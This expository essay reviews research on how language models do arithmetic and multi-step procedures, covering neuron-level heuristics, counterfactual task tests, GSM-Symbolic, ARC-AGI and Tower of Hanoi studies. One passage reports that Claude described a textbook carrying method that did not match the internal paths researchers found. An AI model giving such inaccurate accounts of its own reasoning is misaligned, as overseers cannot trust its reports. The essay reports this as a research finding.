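Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that many neurons each respond to one simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. If other neurons do the same for answers that end in 8 and answers close to 160, the correct answer, 158, gets the highest total score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because no single neuron computes the answer and the order of the heuristics doesn't matter.

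In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the circuit working well, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple pattern. The match could be loose, because a neuron counted even if the prompts that activated it had an overlap of just over 60% with those that fitted the pattern.

Silencing neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

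The same mechanism explains many of the errors. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but on average those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The model had relevant rules, but their combined support for the correct answer was too low. In Pythia, these rules developed gradually from the earliest training stage at which the model could do arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of the sudden switch from memorization to a better method that occurs in grokking.

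### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used a second network to break the model's activations into features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced how these features influence one another when the model adds 36 and 59.

One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits and contains the equivalent of a small addition table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

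The researchers then interfered with both paths. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" could not produce these predictions, so the model has learned a piece of arithmetic that it can use in different contexts.

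When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This doesn't match the paths they found, so a model's description of its own method is poor evidence of what happens in the network.

Some errors in a newer model look like a failure of only one such path. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count items in long lists. On lists too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, it gave the right count in only 9 of 56 replies, but the right last digit in 49. In 32 of the 47 wrong replies, the count was exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240. The other models did not make such errors, so they may count differently.

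### Interpolation, lookup or algorithm

The helix and the bag of heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same calculation. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of ten, and one that responds to a broad range of sums follows a much longer wave. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, which a few simple waves don't describe well.

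The two teams disagree more about what to call the result than about the result itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models learn "complex mathematical algorithms", while Nikankin and colleagues say the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. The first description is reasonable if an algorithm is any definite procedure, but neither study found a procedure that works for numbers of any length, as addition on paper does.

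For short sums, the evidence best supports the view that models combine two calculations. One gives the last digit exactly, using something like a lookup table with 100 entries. The other approximates the size of the sum by interpolating in a latent space ordered by size, where nearby numbers have similar effects. The combination works even for pairs of numbers the model may never have seen. It would also explain why models can get most short sums exactly right and still make mistakes that are off by 10 or 100.

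The rotation network is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks only interpolate. It received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no given distances between them, so it had to learn an arrangement in which the missing answers followed from the known ones. But each number appeared about 34 times in each position during training, so all the missing pairs lie inside the training space by Marcus's 1998 definition, and the network's success still counts as interpolation. The network also can't go beyond its table, because it has no symbol for any number above 112.

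### From short sums to long ones

A model can find 36 + 59 from the last digit and an estimate that is off by up to about 5%. For a 20-digit sum, the estimate would have to be within 5 of the answer, a precision of about one part in 10¹⁹, which is far beyond anything these studies found in a network. For long sums, a model has to build the answer from many tokens and get the carries between them right.

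The studies of language models' internal mechanisms almost entirely avoid this problem. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit into one token, which for Llama 3 8B means numbers up to 1,000, and Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99, so no carry had to pass from one token to another. Models may handle even slightly longer numbers differently, since GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Both teams note that models that process numbers one digit at a time may use other methods.

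In *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, Videla gave a Llama model four consecutive 15-digit numbers and asked for the next one. After 314,582,706,999,999, for example, the model had to write 314,582,707,000,000, which requires carrying across token boundaries and changes three of the five tokens. On problems with such long carries, the model was right at most 18.75% of the time, and its most common mistake was to repeat the last number. Adding 1 is simple arithmetic, so the difficulty lay in coordinating the tokens.

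Written steps can avoid this problem by breaking a long sum into short ones that a single forward pass handles well. This may be how GPT-6.1 Sol got most of its 1,000-digit sums right. But the model must also find the next pair of digits, keep track of the carry and detect its own mistakes. Experiments on sums like 36 + 59 don't test these abilities. A model that misaligns two long numbers can add every pair of digits correctly and still get the wrong answer.

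## Tests with altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also test what a model has learned without looking inside it, by making a problem less familiar while keeping the solution steps the same. If the model runs a general procedure, its accuracy should hardly change.

In practice it is hard to keep the steps exactly the same. Rare numbers tend to be larger, for example, and unusual sentences are harder to guess from context. People probably also do worse on unfamiliar versions of tasks they understand, at least when they have to hurry. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has no procedure.

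### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J because its training text, the 800-gigabyte Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile. They then asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt, and compared its accuracy when the first number was among the most common tenth and when it was among the least common tenth.

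The model got 35.9% of the products right on average, but its accuracy differed by 77.6 percentage points between common and rare numbers. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24, which are about equally hard to multiply by. On addition problems, average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap between common and rare numbers was only 16.8 points.

The researchers also counted how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. By this measure, the gap in multiplication rose to 89.9 points. We would expect this if GPT-J remembered many products from text. The smaller gap in addition fits the evidence that GPT-J has a reusable helix-based method for short sums.

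But these are correlations, and common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method. Frequency also mattered very little in the simplest task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J was nearly perfect at this for both common and rare numbers.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. To decode "Jryy", we go back 13 places from each letter, so J becomes W, r becomes e, and y becomes l, which gives "Well". With a shift of two, "Well" becomes "Ygnn", and we decode it by going back two places. The procedure is the same and needs less counting, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in web text.

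In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode the same 100 sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers. They told it the shift each time and included an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of one, 76% with three and 51% with 13, the three most common shifts. It decoded 2% correctly with a shift of two, and less than 3% with each of the others. For "Well, if they don't come, so be it", enciphered with a shift of two, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

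Frequency doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. But a system that had learned to count back any number of letters would not succeed with one and three but fail with two.

They found similar differences in other tasks:

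| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort them in descending order | 80% |

The formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control, because the two orders appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 did about equally well on both, so reversing the order did not itself make the word lists hard.

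The researchers also kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. They explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the best guess is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a possible answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. With exact decoding, every wrong answer has a first factor of zero, so the second makes no difference. With inexact decoding, a wrong answer can win if it is common enough. GPT-4 turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". If the model scored "Annathon" three times as high on the first factor, but "Annabeth" 100 times as high on the second, it would favor "Annabeth" by about 33 to 1.

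This second effect is weaker evidence of interpolation. A person reading smudged handwriting also does better on ordinary sentences, because context helps them guess unclear words. Comparing different shifts is a better test because the sentences stay the same.

McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They mostly asked the models to answer directly, without written steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. The preview joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time.

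Familiarity still had some effect on o1. In the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely. It also used far more hidden tokens to join the second letters of words than to join the first letters. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. So o1 could apply these procedures to rare versions of the tasks, but doing so seemed to take more computation, and familiarity still affected its accuracy on harder problems.

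### Familiar tasks with new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models did well. One task was two-digit addition, which they changed from base 10 to other bases. In base 9, we carry when a column reaches 9 instead of 10. To add 25 and 16, we start with the units, where 5 + 6 = 11. That is 9 and 2 more, so we write 2 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

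They prompted GPT-4 to work step by step, first without solved examples and then with up to 16:

| Base | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instructions correctly. When asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Familiarity with the base mattered more than closeness to base 10. Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

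The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that lists were numbered from one instead of zero. It correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues see a further sign of memorisation in longer sums. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that length would affect memorised answers less. But independent errors would also produce a steeper fall in base 9. If we treat a four-digit sum as two two-digit sums, the pⁿ rule predicts 0.386², or 14.9%, in base 9, very close to the measured 14.6%. It predicts 96.4% in base 10, where GPT-4 did worse. At three digits in base 9,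 the rule predicts 24%, but GPT-4 scored 32.2%, so the close match at four digits may be partly luck.

The improvement with examples is hard to explain by memory alone. Sixteen solved sums cover very few of the possible pairs, but they raised accuracy in base 9 by about 50 points. GPT-4 seems to have had a method for adding in columns that it could partly adapt to a new base. Accuracy was still about 11 points lower than in base 10, which suggests that the method still depended on familiar cases.

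Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under changed rules if their time is limited, but expect them to succeed if they have time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis, since they give no human results for these tasks. The altered tasks may also be slightly harder than the originals, because sums in base 9, for instance, have more digits on average than sums in base 10.

In a more recent test, Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues went further by changing the meaning of a programming language's symbols. They gave 11 models formal rules in which, for example, "+" means subtraction and "−" means addition, so 7 + 2 is 5. In another version, they replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script. The models had to predict a program's final state, the rule that applied at a step, or the full sequence of steps.

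In CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Pro did reliably well on all three tasks, and even it failed when programs had nested loops and complicated branches. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the result doesn't describe the models of late 2026. Nested loops also add steps, so unfamiliar rules may not have caused that failure.

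### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Because the questions are public, models may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. New numbers reduced accuracy more than new names did. The researchers hypothesised that the models imitated steps from their training data and were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

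They were also struck by how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets of questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* replied that chance alone would produce variation of this size. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is

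√(N × p × (1 − p)).

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, so its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets should typically differ by about 17 points, even if the new numbers had no effect on the model's reasoning.

The same reply compared each model's performance on the original and new questions and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, because a change of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. The reply found some evidence of a general decline when it considered several models together.

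The new questions also used larger numbers. One original problem was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. According to an estimate in ICLR Blogposts, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original, but 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters as large as the model's overall loss of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

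Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and compared each new question with its original. They found a significant change in eight models, but in four of these it was no longer significant once they corrected for the size of the numbers. Of the other four, Phi-2 no longer showed a difference when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to Python, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

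Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. That is a fair reply to the claim that models can't work out which operations a problem needs. But it doesn't settle whether models interpolate, because larger numbers, like longer sums, should lower accuracy whether a model interpolates or follows the right method and occasionally makes mistakes.

### Irrelevant information

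Mirzadeh and colleagues' best-known test added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Every model did worse on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points. Several models did no better even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. The statistical objections don't apply here, since an analysis in ICLR Blogposts found that the drop was significant for all 25 models.

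The more serious objection is that many such clauses are ambiguous. People normally mention a fact because it matters, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis should be left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write extra clauses for 945 questions. These produced almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

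The clause "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" passed in a problem about how many children there are. A rejected clause gave a product's price from the month before, €12, which might leave a reader unsure which price to use.

Progress since 2024 can't explain this result, because the version of GPT-4o tested was current at the time of the original paper. But GPT-5.5 rejected almost 88% of the clauses, and may have kept mainly those that were easy to ignore. A second model used as a judge kept 36% and often disagreed with GPT-5.5 about individual clauses, although the drop on the questions it kept was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. The kiwi problem also seems clear enough to most readers, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The new study makes ambiguity a likely explanation for much of the original drop, but determining how much would require the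 original problems.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

All these tests started from a familiar task. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is instead a set of puzzles in which every rule is new. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

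A simple puzzle of this kind might have a red square and a grey wall. In the first pair, the wall is on the right, and the square moves right until it touches the wall. In the second, the wall is at the bottom, and the square moves down. The new grid has its wall on the left. A solver who has worked out that the square moves towards the wall will move it left. Noticing only that the square moved right and then down is not enough to solve the puzzle.

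The puzzles use only basic concepts that almost everyone has, such as movement, counting, and telling same from different. Nobody can look up the answers, and two to six examples are far too few to train an ordinary neural network. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and Case and Danger cite a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

Chollet's puzzles have gone through three versions:

- ARC-AGI-1 (2019) is the original set.
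- ARC-AGI-2 (2025) leaves out puzzles that a program could solve by trying every simple rule. Its puzzles often combine two or more rules.
- ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grids with small interactive games. Players have to discover each game's rules by trying things out, and then use them to win.

OpenAI's o3 made the first large advance on version 1 in December 2024. It solved 82.8% of the 400 public puzzles for $6,677, or about $17 each, according to figures on Simon Willison's weblog. A setting that used about 172 times as much computing solved 91.5%. At the same price per unit of computing, it would have cost nearly $2,900 per puzzle. Scores on version 2 also rose later. In February 2026, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

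### What a high score means

The amount of computing matters because Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a program solves new problems. With unlimited computing, a program could try one rule after another until one fit the examples, which would not take much intelligence. o3's result was therefore open to different readings. Chollet credited the model with adapting to new tasks, but it used far more computing to gain about nine points, which fits his guess that it adapted by searching, at least on the hardest puzzles.

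The puzzles may also not be very new to a model that has trained on similar ones. Each rule is unique, but all the rules draw on the same small set of concepts. A developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, much as Lake and Baroni did with combinations of words, until most new rules are close to familiar ones. A high score on ARC-AGI is therefore good evidence that a model isn't simply recalling answers, but much weaker evidence that it isn't interpolating in a latent space of rules.

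Case and Danger tested how well a system could do without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot (2026), looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. In the puzzle with the wall, a program could store every "after" grid, which would reproduce the examples perfectly but be long and useless for a new grid. "Move the red square to the wall" is much shorter and also fits all the examples. AlexNot therefore favours simple programs that make few errors.

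AlexNot finds rules by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, and AlexNot keeps several candidate rules instead of one. A person can read every rule it finds.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time, or $0.000035, per puzzle. Case and Danger say it was more than 5,000 times cheaper than the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which means those entries cost roughly 18 cents or more per puzzle. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the contest used hidden puzzles, while developers can study the public ones.

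They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the pair scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle. Contest entries have to run on limited hardware, so this score isn't directly comparable with those of large commercial models. AlexNot needs less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, which leaves nearly all the available time for NVARC.

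AlexNot's score complicates the use of ARC-AGI as a test of neural networks. The program had no training text to remember, yet it solved about one puzzle in eight by searching through combinations of concepts that its designers had supplied. Language models have to get such concepts from their training data, but could then search in the same way. A correct grid therefore doesn't show whether a model found the rule by search or recognised it from similar puzzles.

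## Tests with puzzles and procedures of many steps

The hard part of an ARC-AGI puzzle is finding the rule. In another kind of test, researchers supply the rule, or the whole procedure, and measure how long a model can follow it without a mistake. A model that has learned to carry out procedures should do well on such a test, because it has nothing to discover and each step is easy.

### Following a written procedure

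Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers, x and y, and a list of steps such as:

- S₃ = x + y
- S₄ = S₃ − y
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ y
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄

With x = 6 and y = 3, the results are 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12. The last step needs the value of S₄ from three steps earlier.

They asked 15 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights, to solve 55,000 problems of this kind and write out the steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on lists of 5 steps to 20% on lists of 95.

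If every step had the same chance of going wrong, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply 0.63¹⁹, or about 0.015%, at 95 steps. The measured decline is much slower, probably because the average combines models and operations with very different accuracy. Two models scored very low at every length, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication can produce numbers with more than 190 digits, which makes the arithmetic itself hard in some long problems. But accuracy still fell with length, from 59.6% to 33.6%, when all the values stayed below 100.

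The researchers also varied which earlier values a step could use. Accuracy was about 24 points lower when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier than when they could use only the latest value. The operations were the same in both cases, so part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right value in the text.

### Step accuracy and horizon length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler task. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. If the words are worth 12, −5 and 30, the right answers are 12, 7 and 37.

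They measured a model's horizon length, the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistake drops below 50%. With a constant step accuracy p and no corrections, the pⁿ rule gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, but the increase in p would hardly show on a test with short questions.

Qwen3-32B, an open model that had to answer without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

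To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even after 100 turns with only correct answers, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text lowered accuracy somewhat. Wrong answers in the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also made more errors when the history contained some. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It likely occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

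This breaks the pⁿ rule's assumption that errors are independent, and it makes long tasks harder than the rule predicts. But the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they could reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern of the text. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked out each turn more independently.

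Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six words at once, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. The researchers then found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. If GPT-5's errors were independent and uncorrected, its accuracy per step would be about 99.99%. But a model can add up a list in any order, or in groups, so 2,176 words may not require 2,176 sequential steps.

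### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To free the largest of n disks, the player must first move the other n − 1 to the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disk once and puts the other n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

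T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1,

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Researchers can therefore make the task much longer without changing its rules.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic at Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the checker-jumping puzzle, n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

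The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to write a complete list of moves, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning versions, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both versions scored almost zero.

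This collapse is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved nearly all puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves. If we take "nearly all" as 95%, the pⁿ rule predicts that it would solve 66% of puzzles with eight disks and 43% with nine, but most of the models had collapsed before nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental difficulty with exact computation.

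The length of a solution did not predict well where a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. It also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, usually making a mistake within the first four or so. The researchers suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. This would fit the view that models depend on similar examples, but the researchers could not check it because they had no access to the training data.

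### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that the experiments had not measured reasoning. Listing each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for 13 disks needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the token limit. The reply also cited a replication in which a model stopped partway through and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

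The token limit can't explain most of the collapse. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that only cut its answer short would have listed correct moves until it stopped.

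They also tested whether random choice caused the failures, since language models normally pick each token partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with random choice, but none when it always chose the most probable token.

Lawsen correctly objected that models had scored zero for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs. Lawsen also suggested that the models had recognised the impossible puzzles, but output labelling a puzzle impossible is weak evidence of this. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes labelled solvable river crossings "logically impossible" too.

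Lawsen's best-known experiment asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could clearly state the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that probably appears many times in their training text, so writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself. Supplying the method in the prompt may not have helped, at least for this puzzle, because the models could already produce it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying the method also didn't help with checker jumping, whose solution is less well known.

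Sinha and colleagues argued that the models began by following the right plan but later failed to execute it. This explains the results better than a general inability to reason does. It is still a real weakness, because the models couldn't follow to the end a procedure that works for any number of disks.

### A replication with smaller stages

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output limits as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

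They then let two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, and problems appeared with as few as four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

The river-crossing results were very different when the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, the largest of which take nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it also used the most tokens on those puzzles.

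The size of the boat explains the difference. A boat for four can take two pairs across, and one pair can then bring it back to fetch another. Repeating these two moves works for any number of pairs, and no conflict can arise because everyone travels with their own agent. With a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and only a few sequences of crossings are safe. The model could therefore repeat a simple pattern for a long time but had trouble searching for a solution when few existed. These results come from ten attempts at each puzzle with one model.

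### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini to complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model is small and does not use extended reasoning.

Each prompt included the strategy and requested only one move. In a well-known strategy for the Tower of Hanoi with an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, either one peg to the right or from the last peg back to the first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The current position and the previous move are therefore enough to determine the next move. An ordinary program passed these from each request to the next, so the model never saw a long history.

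The program also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first is more probable by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, so the right answer wins with probability

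pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. With p = 0.99 and the same voting rule, the chance is still 34%.

Voting helps this much only when each vote is on a single step. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on complete answers made little difference. Two attempts are less likely to agree exactly when the answer contains more steps, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps per request.

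The formula also assumes that errors on the same move are independent. In a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of the model never failed on the same move. In the full puzzle, however, some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

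The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large puzzles are too unfamiliar for a language model. Long solutions in the earlier tests therefore probably failed because the models attempted many moves in one run, not because of the size of the puzzle itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also worked in stages, but without a supplied strategy or voting, and it had to find more than one move at a time.

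The whole system produced this success, though. People chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a program stored the position and counted the votes. The result shows that a model with occasional random errors can be part of a very reliable process, but not that it could organise such a process alone.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in checker jumping when they gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time.

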